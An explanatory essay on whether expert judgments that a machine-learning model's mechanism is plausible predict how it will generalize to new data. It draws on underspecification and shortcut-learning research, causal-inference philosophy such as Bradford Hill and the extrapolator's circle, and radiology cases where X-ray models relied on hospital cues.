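# Does a Plausible Mechanism Show That a Model's Learned Behavior Will Generalize?

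## What does it mean to call a learned behavior's mechanism plausible?

Machine learning is a way of getting a computer to find a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. For example, a hospital supplies old X-rays with their diagnoses, and a training program adjusts a large set of numbers until its answers match those diagnoses. The adjusted numbers make up a model. The model's learned behavior is the rule it follows from inputs to outputs, which may not be the rule its designers intended. The model generalizes if that behavior also gives right answers on cases outside its training.

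A learned behavior's mechanism is plausible when a person judges that it fits what is known about causes in the field. Doctors would find it plausible for a model to detect pneumonia from cloudy areas in the lungs, because that fits what they know about the disease. Many would distrust a model that relied on the hospital's name in the corner of the X-ray, even if it had the same record. They would be using the mechanism's plausibility to predict how the model will perform on unfamiliar data. How often such predictions are right is an empirical question, and nobody can test it without first defining some of the terms.

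### What a test score covers

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure for an audience of philosophers. Developers collect pairs of inputs and correct answers, assume that all the pairs come from one source (a single probability distribution), and split them at random into a training set and a test set. They use the training set to choose a rule from a large family of candidates. They then use the test set, which they may not consult while choosing, to estimate how often the rule is right. The split matters because a flexible enough model, such as a deep neural network (the layered kind of model behind most modern systems), can fit even pure noise in the training set and then fail on the next sample.

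An untouched test set exposes that failure, known as overfitting, and gives a fair estimate of future accuracy. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right, its true accuracy is very probably within about two percentage points of 90%.

That estimate holds for future cases from the same source, called in-distribution data. Data from a systematically different source are out-of-distribution. The source may differ in domain, such as another hospital, another state or a later year, and any change in the statistics between training and use is called a distribution shift. The mathematics behind the test score gives no guarantee once the source has changed. The model may still do well, but its score doesn't show whether it will, because the score counts right answers and many different rules can produce the same right answers.

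### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a bakery wants a program that tells whether a loaf is done. It has records of 400 loaves, 300 for training and 100 for testing. The loaves taken out before 40 minutes were pale and doughy inside, and the rest were dark and done. The program could use the rule "done if it baked for at least 40 minutes" or the rule "done if the crust is darker than a reference card". Both rules get all 400 loaves right, so the test results give no reason to prefer either.

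Now suppose the bakery adds honey to the dough. Honey browns fast, so a loaf turns dark after 25 minutes while its middle is still raw. The crust rule fails on this loaf, but the time rule still works. Suppose instead that the recipe stays the same but the oven's heating element wears out. Loaves are now pale and raw after 40 minutes, so the time rule fails and the crust rule still works. Which rule still works depends on what has changed, even though time in the oven helps cause a loaf to be done and crust color does not.

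Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a case of this sort by training a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always at the top left or bottom right. Moons were also smaller. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. A person would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the right rule.

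D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this situation underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They took the idea from systems of equations with more unknowns than equations, which have many solutions, and they acknowledged earlier work on the same phenomenon under names such as "predictive multiplicity". In their usage, a training procedure is underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Which model it returns may then depend on an arbitrary detail.

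D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration is an epidemic. In a standard model of contagion, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease passes from person to person and D is how long a patient stays infectious. We can estimate only this difference from early case counts, not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.5 per day with D = 4 days and β = 0.3 per day with D = 20 days both give growth of 0.25 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But at the epidemic's peak, about 15% of the population is infectious in the first case and about 53% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show pairs of forecasts whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

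Both forecasts in that example rest on the correct causal story, so its plausibility gives us no reason to prefer either one. To choose between them, we can use outside knowledge of the quantities involved, such as medical data on how long patients remain infectious, which epidemiologists use to narrow their models.

Large neural networks can also score alike on one test and differently on another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, varying only the random numbers used at the start of training. On the ordinary test, all 50 scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its rank on the pixelated pictures.

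They found the same thing in genetics with much simpler models. Many genetic variants are inherited together so often that one can stand in for another, and the researchers built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of stand-ins. The scores did about equally well on British volunteers, but their performance varied widely on volunteers whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the scores' performance in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

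D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures caused by underspecification from those that occur because the best possible score on familiar data *requires* the wrong rule. They cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored lower on the test. A developer who insists on a sensible rule therefore has to accept lower measured accuracy in some cases but not in others.

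### Causes, effects and shortcuts

A feature is a property of the input, or a pattern inside the model, that the model's output depends on. Features can be related in different ways to the target, which is the thing the model predicts, and the bakery example includes most of these relations.

A causal feature is a cause of the target, and an anticausal feature is an effect of it. If the target is whether a loaf of bread is done, time in the oven is a causal feature. The hollow sound a baker listens for when tapping the bottom of the loaf is anticausal, because it results from the loaf being done. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that predicting from effects is common in machine learning. For example, a person who intends to write a 7 makes a mark, and a program that reads the digit infers the intention from the mark. Diagnosing a disease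 from its symptoms is also anticausal.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the target in the training data but not in the settings where the model is meant to work. If the bakery trained a camera system on photographs in which finished loaves always sat on a wire rack, the rack would be a shortcut. A chest drain in an X-ray is also a shortcut for a model meant to find collapsed lungs before treatment, because the drain is part of the treatment.

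A relation is stable if it stays the same across the domains under consideration. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) call a feature stable if, once it is known, the probability of the target is the same in every domain. Bell and Wang (2024) give an everyday example in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. The moon's phase governs both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so nighttime light predicts the tides reasonably well, even though shining a lamp on the harbor would not change them.

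The moonlight example shows that "not causal" and "not stable" are different properties. A feature is causal if changing it would change the outcome. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers may help predict a country's birth rate even though breeding more of them would not increase it. Stability concerns what stays the same across places and times, whether or not anyone intervenes.

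A causal relation can also be unstable. Minutes in the oven is a cause of doneness, but the relation between them shifted when the heating element wore out. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness* (2024) treats separately the case where a shortcut feature directly causes the outcome, so a shift in the feature also changes how common the outcome is. Effects of the outcome can be unstable predictors too. Grote and colleagues note that many early symptoms of COVID-19 were real effects of infection but lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. Eastwood and colleagues rightly write that stable features are "often", not always, direct causes of the target.

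A claim that a feature is stable also needs to specify the domains where it holds. Bell and Wang observe that researchers ask for correlations that hold "in general" but seldom specify where. No rule holds under every conceivable change, so requiring unlimited stability would disqualify every feature. The crust rule, for example, is stable only across bakeries that use plain dough.

Much of the literature uses the word "spurious" for several of these properties without separating them. In statistics a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but Bell and Wang found that only 12 of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed (4%) used a causal sense. Papers called a correlation spurious because it failed on new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), did harm (28%) or would not have been used by a human (18%), and some papers mixed several senses. In *Spurious Correlations in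 Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) first describe spurious features as "non-essential", such as the background of a picture, and then say they are called spurious because they tend to change between settings. Both descriptions are often true of backgrounds, but a definition that combines them assumes that features that look irrelevant are the ones that fail.

### The world, the model and the person judging

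A doctor who says a model's mechanism makes sense could be wrong about the disease or about the model. The remark covers three separate matters.

The mechanism in the world is the causal process that links the feature to the target. It doesn't depend on the model, and researchers establish it through experiments and knowledge of the field. The mechanism in the model is the computation that turns its input into its output. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers alter the feature or switch off part of the model (ablation) and watch the output. They also draw saliency maps, which show the parts of an input that most affected the output by some chosen measure. Plausibility is a separate matter of whether a person finds the proposed mechanism believable, and researchers measure it by asking people.

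Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made a closely related distinction for explanations of language software. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a system that highlights sensible words when its answer is right and stray punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions because the odd highlights would alert them to wrong answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system works. They worry most about a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful account of why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

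Plausibility and faithfulness may be related. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), which studies the reasons language models write for their own answers, reports a positive correlation between the two. This is only weak evidence about how humans judge plausibility, because the sample was small and another language model did the grading.

Looking inside a model does not always show which features it uses, either. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "the" must be masculine or feminine. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, researchers might find a unit in the network that switches on the masculine form. The unit might respond to "doctor", which would make the program biased, or to "male", which would not. Every training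 sentence fits both descriptions, so researchers would need a sentence about a female doctor to tell which is right. The description of a mechanism can therefore be underspecified too, and a person may judge a mechanism plausible when the evidence supports two descriptions equally but only one warrants that judgment.

### Veto, evidence or tie-breaker

People put plausibility judgments to different uses, and the uses need different amounts of support.

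The most demanding is the veto, under which no model goes into service unless someone can give a believable account of why its features predict the target. A draft white paper for American insurance regulators came close to this, at least as described by NAMIC, a trade group for insurers that would have to comply. NAMIC's *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* complains that the draft tells regulators to require a showing of "causation/intuitiveness" for all rating factors, the facts about a customer that help to set the price. That phrase combines causation, which is a fact about the world, with intuitiveness, which depends on the person reviewing the file. Whether a veto is justified depends on whether models with implausible mechanisms fail on new data so often, and do so much damage, that rejecting all of them regardless of their scores does more good than harm.

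Plausibility can also be evidence to weigh alongside test scores, trials in new settings and the model's past record. For example, Grote and colleagues report the view that, where developers have validated a model on data like those it will encounter, software that explains the model might at best serve as an "additional plausibility check". The question is then how much, if at all, the plausibility judgment changes the probability that the model will hold up in a particular new domain, beyond what the scores and other evidence already show.

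The least demanding use of plausibility is to break ties between models with equal scores on familiar data. It requires only that the more plausible model do better on new data more often than not. Underspecification guarantees that such ties will occur, and without some way to break them, the choice depends on the random numbers used at the start of training. A developer who chooses the more plausible model gives up no measured accuracy. The skin-cancer model is not an example of this use, because a model that ignored the ink would have had a lower score.

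Some invented figures show how using plausibility as evidence differs from using it as a veto. Suppose 30 of every 100 plausible models fail when they move to a new hospital, and 40 of every 100 implausible ones do. If a plausible and an implausible model have the same test accuracy, picking the plausible one carries a 30% risk of failure, compared with 35% for picking at random. That difference justifies a modest adjustment in favor of plausible models. Rejecting every implausible model, however, would exclude 60 sound models for every 40 bad ones, and would still let through the 30 of every 100 plausible models that fail.

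## How much could a plausibility judgment tell us in principle?

If the models an expert judges plausible fail 30% of the time, and those the expert judges implausible fail 40% of the time, the expert's judgment is only slightly better than none. To see how much better it could be, we can evaluate it the way doctors evaluate a diagnostic test, by asking how often the test comes back positive in people who have a disease and how often in people who don't. Here, a positive result is a verdict of "plausible", and the condition it is meant to detect is that a model works outside the place where its developers trained it.

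### The verdict as a diagnostic test

In an example with invented numbers, 200 models have passed their in-house tests, and 100 of them also work at other hospitals. Experts who don't know which models work call the mechanism plausible for 80 of the 100 that work and 40 of the 100 that fail. So 67% of the models they call plausible work (80 of 120), compared with 25% of those they call implausible (20 of 80). Without the experts, a buyer would have given each model a 50% chance of working elsewhere.

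The likelihood ratio measures the strength of each verdict as evidence. It is the probability of the verdict if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For "plausible" it is 80% divided by 40%, or 2. For "implausible" it is 20% divided by 60%, or one third. To update a probability, we write it as odds and multiply by the ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 1 after a "plausible" verdict, which is 67%, and 1 to 3 after an "implausible" one, which is 25%. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. If the expert with the 30% and 40% failure rates finds half of all models plausible, that expert's "plausible" verdict has a ratio of only about 1.26.

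The same verdict can justify different decisions in different fields. Suppose 90% of models that pass in-house tests also work elsewhere, which is odds of 9 to 1. An "implausible" verdict from the first group of experts lowers the odds to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance, so a hospital that rejected such models would discard three good ones for every bad one. Where only 10% of models work elsewhere, a "plausible" verdict raises the chance to just 18%.

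The likelihood ratio also has to be estimated from models with similar test scores. Otherwise, if experts tend to find accurate models more plausible, the ratio will partly reflect the test score, which the buyer already has. Second opinions can also lead to double counting. Two verdicts of "plausible" multiply the odds by 2 × 2, giving the model an 80% chance of generalizing, only if one expert's mistakes don't make the other's more likely. Two radiologists who learned from the same textbooks will often make the same mistake, so their agreement should raise the odds by less.

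A plausibility judgment can add to the test score only by drawing on knowledge that isn't in the test data. *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality* makes a similar argument about population studies of disease, that biological knowledge bears on whether a factor causes a disease but comes from outside the study and is a poor guide to whether the study was sound.

### Explanations found afterwards

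The 40% is the most doubtful number in the example, because experts usually see a model after it has produced its results, and people are good at explaining results. Suppose experts find a believable story for 75 of the 100 failures and still for 80 of the 100 successes. The likelihood ratio of "plausible" then drops to 1.07, and the verdict raises a buyer's probability from 50% to about 52%.

| Experts and verdict | Models that work | Models that fail | Share that work |
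|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, "plausible" | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| Strict, "implausible" | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Lenient, "plausible" | 80 | 75 | 52% |
| Lenient, "implausible" | 20 | 25 | 44% |

An expert can easily become lenient by accepting a pattern because it has a plausible explanation, when the opposite pattern would have had one too. Suppose a car insurer learns from its model that customers who pay by the year have fewer accidents than those who pay by the month. An underwriter can explain that people who plan ahead also drive carefully. If the model had shown the opposite, the underwriter could have explained that people with enough cash to pay for a year drive faster cars. Both explanations sound reasonable, so having one gives the insurer very little evidence about whether the pattern will hold next year.

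Buis and van Roosmalen (2021), in *Turtles all the way down*, write that many medical research reports elaborate on a possible biological mechanism as if having one were a sign of good work. As a remedy, *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* cites the statisticians Cox and Wermuth's point that a relationship predicted in advance is much more convincing than one explained later. It also suggests that researchers whose results agree with what they already believed ask whether they would have given the results less weight if they had contradicted those beliefs.

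A prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation thought of afterwards because it can turn out wrong. Suppose the underwriter makes three forecasts before seeing any data: annual payers will have fewer accidents, the gap will be wider among young drivers than old ones, and it will be wider for crashes the customer caused than for those others caused. If the pattern is a quirk of one year's records, each forecast has roughly an even chance of coming true, and all three come true about one time in eight. Suppose all three come true 60% of the time if the underwriter's theory is right. The likelihood ratio is then 4.8, which would raise a 50% chance that the pattern is real to 83%. An explanation the underwriter thinks of afterwards can be equally strong evidence if it yields new forecasts and someone checks them against fresh records.

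When lenient experts can't find a plausible mechanism, which is rare, their judgment can still be informative. Suppose they find one for 98 of the 100 models that work and 75 of the 100 that fail. Finding a mechanism then raises the chance that a model works only from 50% to 57%, but of the 27 models for which they find none, only 2 work, or about 7%. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a similar rule in 2004, writing that if nobody can conceive of a plausible mechanism from X to Y, it is safe to conclude that X does not cause Y (quoted in Pérez-González and Iranzo, 2021, *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*). By 2008 he thought the rule was of little use in the social sciences, because people can imagine a mechanism linking almost any two social facts. In fields where mechanisms are harder to imagine, the rule can fail because experts may not think of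 the true one.

### Why Bradford Hill would not demand plausibility

Austin Bradford Hill was a British medical statistician known for his research on smoking and lung cancer. His 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease* listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal, the sixth of which was plausibility. He said plausibility would help, but called it "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because what people find plausible depends on the biological knowledge of their day.

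In the eighteenth century, Percival Pott noticed that chimney sweeps had far more scrotal cancer than other men, and no biological knowledge of the time could support or refute him. In the nineteenth century, a prize-winning essayist ridiculed the idea that a passenger on an emigrant ship might blame his typhus on the vermin there. We now know that lice carry typhus. Hill also described about a thousand workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales. Over ten years, 16 of them died of lung cancer and 11 of cancer of the nasal sinuses. At ordinary death rates, the expected numbers were one death from lung cancer and a fraction of one from sinus cancer. Nobody had identified the agent responsible, but Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to accept the figures as proof of a grave hazard. With evidence this strong, an "implausible" verdict with a likelihood ratio of one third would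 hardly matter.

Hill's seventh consideration was coherence, by which he meant that a causal interpretation should not seriously conflict with well-known facts about the disease. This is a weaker demand than plausibility, and it separates two things an expert may mean by "implausible". The expert may mean that a model contradicts established medicine, for example by rating strokes less likely as blood pressure rises. Such contradictions should be rare among models that work, so finding one is strong evidence against a model. Or the expert may mean only that the model goes beyond what is established, for example by relying on an unfamiliar blood protein. That may be common among models that work, especially in a young field, and it reflects the state of the field more than the quality of the model, so recording both complaints simply as "implausible" mixes strong evidence with weak.

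Hill was asking whether changing a workplace would change the health of the people in it. Prediction requires less, because a predictor doesn't have to be a cause. Moonlight, for example, can predict the tides without moving them. So if it is too strict to require plausibility before accepting a cause, we have even less reason to require it before accepting a predictor.

### When a direct test settles the matter

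A hospital that wants to know whether a model works on its own patients can test it on them. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model that works gets 90% of cases right there and a model that fails gets 70%. If the model gets 45 of 50 local cases right, that result is about 336 times more probable for a model that works. If the odds were even before the experts judged the mechanism, a model with a plausible mechanism now has a 99.9% chance of working there and a model with an implausible one has a 99.1% chance, so the experts' opinion adds almost nothing to the local test.

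If the model gets nine of only ten local cases right, the likelihood ratio is 3.2. The chance of success is then 86% for the plausible model and 52% for the implausible one, so the opinion still matters a good deal. This may be the usual situation with a rare disease, since a hospital could wait years for 50 confirmed cases.

Even a large local test covers only the place and period its cases came from, and repeating it elsewhere can reproduce its biases. Hill gives an example from a study of whether domestic crises bring on stomach ulcers. Researchers question patients admitted for ulcer surgery and compare them with patients admitted for hernia repair. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to the hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia repair. The ulcer group will therefore contain more men in crisis even if crises have no effect on ulcers, and no number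 of exact repetitions would remove the error.

The chest drain creates the same problem for a model that detects collapsed lungs. If ten hospitals take their X-rays after inserting the drain, a model that relies on the drain will pass tests at all ten, then fail at the first hospital that takes the X-ray before inserting it. A doctor who knew the model relied on the drain could predict this failure without any data from that hospital.

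In other cases nobody can run the test in advance because using the model changes the data. Grote and colleagues call this performativity and give the example of financial models that shape the markets they describe. The insurer's model might do the same. Once customers learn that paying by the year lowers the premium, careless drivers will pay by the year too. An underwriter who understood that annual payment doesn't make anyone drive better could foresee this, even though the model would pass every test on past records.

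A plausibility judgment can therefore still be useful after a model has passed many direct tests, but it may add less. If 95% of models that have worked at five hospitals also work at a sixth, a "plausible" verdict with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the chance only to 97%. An "implausible" verdict would lower it to 86% if its likelihood ratio were still one third. That is a large assumption, because the models that worked at five hospitals despite being judged implausible may be the ones whose mechanisms the experts misjudged.

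### Evidence of mechanism

Some philosophers give mechanisms a larger role than Hill did. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) describes an extreme form of this view, in which a causal inference is warranted if and only if someone has identified the mechanism. It contrasts this with a "black box" view, in which the data can be enough. Hill's conclusion about the nickel refinery would be unwarranted under the extreme view but acceptable under the black box view.

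Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that medicine needs evidence of both correlation and mechanism to establish a cause. They meant this as a standard as well as a description of how doctors have usually established causes. Pérez-González and Iranzo, who reject the standard, explain the reasoning behind it. A correlation may come from a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the effect, and knowing the mechanism helps rule that out. But knowing a mechanism isn't enough to determine the net effect, because another mechanism may work against it. Exercise, for example, burns calories but also stimulates appetite. Later writers extended the requirement to extrapolating a result from one population to another. On their account, researchers must first establish that the relevant mechanisms are similar in both.

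Pérez-González and Iranzo reply that knowledge of mechanisms often helps researchers decide what to test, which is different from supporting the conclusion. For example, knowing that high blood pressure arises differently in different ethnic groups may lead researchers to compare a drug's effects across those groups. The trial's results then provide the evidence, and earlier statistics or clinical lore might have led the researchers to the same comparison.

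They also argue that a mechanism is no better than a correlation as a guide to what will happen in a new setting. Soldiers on fixed rations lose weight when they exercise more, but people who choose their own meals may eat more and lose no weight, even though exercise burns calories for them too. A single mechanism can even have opposite effects. Isoprenaline acts on receptors in both the heart and the blood vessels, and it may raise or lower a patient's blood pressure.

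Pérez-González and Iranzo do accept mechanisms as reliable for one purpose, casting doubt on an extrapolation. This requires finding only one relevant difference between two populations, whereas justifying an extrapolation by similarity requires comparing nearly every stage at which they might differ. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, describe a case with such a difference. A nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu cut severe malnutrition by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months, but a similar program in Bangladesh had little effect. Children's bodies presumably use food in much the same way in both places, but the Bangladeshi program taught mothers, while in rural Bangladesh men do the shopping and mothers-in-law run many of the kitchens. Families also gave much of the food to other relatives.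 Knowing only that men did the shopping would have given a planner reason to doubt that the program would work there.

Such a difference removes a reason for confidence, but as Pérez-González and Iranzo note, it doesn't show that the result is false in the new place. In terms of the diagnostic test, our estimate moves back toward the rate at which models generally succeed in unfamiliar settings. If half of them do, discovering that a new hospital uses a different scanner might lower our estimate from 90% toward 50%. Lowering it further would require more evidence, such as knowing that the model performs poorly on that scanner's images.

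### The extrapolator's circle

The extrapolator's circle, which Steel named in his book *Across the Boundaries*, is a problem for anyone who would defend mechanisms by proposing to check whether the mechanism is the same in the new setting. We study rats because we cannot run certain experiments on people. To know that rats are a good guide, we need to know that the relevant mechanism is the same in people. But if we knew that, we would already know what we wanted to learn and would not need the rats.

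Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, states the circle in symbols. Suppose an experiment in population A shows that X causes Y by way of Z, and we want to know whether X causes Y in population B. We could confirm that X causes Z and that Z causes Y in B, but that would show that X causes Y in B without using the experiment in A. A hospital buying a diagnostic model faces the same circle. To confirm that each feature is still associated with the disease among its own patients, the hospital would need their diagnoses, and with those it could test the model directly.

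Steel's solution, which he called comparative process tracing, is to compare only the stages where the two populations are most likely to differ, particularly late stages through which any effect must pass. Trott retells the book's main example in a review, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Aflatoxins, poisons made by mold, cause liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed them to people to see which animal was the better guide, so they compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice neutralized the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed a type of mutation that the poison causes in rats. The researchers needed to know only part of the human mechanism to conclude that rats were the better guide.

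Khosrowi objects that this example is unusually favorable. People had already eaten aflatoxins and some had developed liver cancer, so the researchers were explaining something that had happened. A government planning a new policy wants to predict an effect that has not occurred, and the late stages of the process, where Steel recommends looking, do not yet exist in the target population. Khosrowi also distinguishes differences in the amount of something from differences in its effect. In his simplest model, the effect of an intervention is b + gW, where W might be the amount of extra tutoring, g is how much each unit of tutoring adds to the effect, and b is the effect without tutoring. If b = 2, g = 1 and W = 3, the effect is 5. At a school with W = 1 and the same b and g, the effect would be 3. But if pupils there are ashamed of needing tutoring, g might be −1, and the effect would then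 be 1, which researchers could not discover by measuring only the amount of tutoring.

Buyers of predictive models are often better placed than Khosrowi's government. A hospital can inspect its own X-rays before it has any confirmed diagnoses, and it can quickly find out whether its doctors insert chest drains before or after taking them. These checks are comparative process tracing at the stage most likely to differ, and they avoid the circle because they need no diagnoses. The advantage disappears when using the model would change how people behave. Trott recounts Steel's example of a Malaysian village where a new irrigation scheme allowed two rice crops a year. At first both landowners and laborers earned more. Then the quick turnaround between crops made it worthwhile for landowners to rent harvesting machines, and the laborers' wages fell. The scheme itself would have made a previously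 accurate account of the village economy inaccurate.

### Many mechanisms, one set of data

We may not know the mechanism even in the old setting. In *Position*, McCormick (2026) argues that when researchers observe only indirect signs of a process, many incompatible mechanisms will usually fit what they see, and predicting accurately does not establish which is right. His example is the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells and stagnant water did predict outbreaks, and cleaning up cities because of the theory often improved health. But the same observations fit germ theory, since dirty places also expose people to germs.

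His mathematical version considers two mechanisms that would produce exactly the same data but imply different answers to some further question. Suppose a model will work at a new hospital under the first mechanism but fail under the second. A procedure that uses only the data must predict "work" with the same probability, p, in both cases. It is therefore wrong with probability 1 − p if the first mechanism is the real one and with probability p if the second is. At least one of those probabilities is 50% or more, so no procedure can beat a coin flip in its worst case, even with more data of the same kind.

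New kinds of data can help separate explanations that fit the existing data equally well. Gregor Mendel bred peas whose second generation had four combinations of shape and color in the ratio 9:3:3:1. His theory of inherited factors explains this ratio. So does a rule that two weighted coin flips determine shape and color, regardless of the parents. If each flip has a 3/4 chance of giving the more common trait, both traits appear together 9/16 of the time, and the other products match too. Ten thousand more peas from the same cross would not separate the two explanations. But if we cross a first-generation hybrid with a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the coin-flip rule still predicts 9:3:3:1.

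McCormick also trained 60 copies of a small neural network on simulated peas from the original cross and had each predict the results of the new one. Among copies with nearly the best test scores, the four predicted probabilities differed from the group's average by a total of 0.095. The total fell to 0.029 when the training data included the new cross and labels showing which cross each pea came from. These figures measure agreement, and networks can agree on a wrong answer. If every network had applied the 9:3:3:1 ratio to the new cross, they would all have agreed, but each would have been off by 0.625 on the same scale.

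The argument rules out inferring a mechanism from the data alone, but it weakens the case for plausibility judgments less than it may seem to, for two reasons. The first is that incompatible mechanisms can give the same answer to the question at hand. The bad-air theory and the germ theory both predict less disease in a city that removes its sewage, so an official who believed the wrong one would still have predicted correctly. McCormick accepts this and says that two mechanisms count as equivalent for any question they answer alike. The two theories give different answers to other questions, such as whether water that looks and smells clean is safe to drink.

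The other reason is that a 50% error rate in the worst case is compatible with a much lower one on average. If what we know from outside the data makes the first mechanism nine times as probable as the second, a person who always bets on the first will be wrong 10% of the time. McCormick says that anyone who uses simplicity to choose between mechanisms is adding an assumption and should declare it. The same applies to plausibility. When the data don't favor either mechanism, an expert's judgment can still help us choose, but it then depends entirely on the expert's other knowledge. If the expert is only good at telling stories, the judgment's likelihood ratio is close to 1. McCormick worries that language models will make matters worse by turning rival explanations into a single fluent account, though he says that how often they do so is still an empirical question.

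Researchers who study the computation inside a neural network have an advantage over those who study disease. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that these researchers can observe every part of the network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any internal value at will. They can therefore distinguish two networks that give the same outputs by different steps, whereas epidemiologists may not be able to distinguish two theories of an epidemic in this way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a faithful explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. They also acknowledge that knowing the parts completely has not yet led to understanding the whole. Even a complete understanding would cover only the network, so a baker who had traced every step by which the program judges a loaf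 from its crust would still need to know what honey does to dough.

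## What does radiology show about models that learned the wrong thing?

Radiology is a good field for finding out whether models with implausible mechanisms fail, because researchers have often worked out what an X-ray model was using and also tested it on patients from elsewhere. The best-known cases date from 2018 to 2024, which is old for machine learning, but later work has improved the methods more than it has changed the findings. Most of the scores below are AUROCs. A model's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

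### Pneumonia models that recognized the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

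A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading even without the Indiana result, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. If we pick one patient with pneumonia and one without at random from the combined data, nearly three quarters of the time the sick one comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A model that can tell the hospitals apart can rank all those pairs correctly by giving Mount Sinai patients higher scores. Sorting patients by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861.

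Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. But the token wasn't necessary, since an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.

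This showed that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital to make its predictions, but not that it did. To test whether it did, the researchers built training sets of the same size and with the same overall rate of pneumonia, varying only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. The last three rows of the table come from that experiment.

| Training data | AUROC on new patients from the training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
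|---|---|---|
| NIH only | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both, as collected | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Both, 5% pneumonia at each | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Both, 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Both, 9.9% at NIH, 0.1% at Mount Sinai | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the networks did about as well in Indiana as at home, but when the rates were unequal, their home scores rose and their Indiana scores fell far behind. Only the rates differed between the training sets, so this is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

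It is less clear how much the shortcut lowered accuracy in Indiana. The network trained on both hospitals' data as collected had the largest drop of the three ordinary networks, but it also had the highest score in Indiana. Much of its drop came from an inflated home score, and its larger training set may have made up for any harm from the shortcut. In the constructed sets, which were all the same size, the networks with the shortcut scored lower in Indiana. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the margins of error overlap.

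### COVID-19 models and their two sources

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical one in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its positive examples came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers, and its negative examples came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as lettering or cropping, therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

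The researchers' networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays, where the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region, also did much worse on outside data.

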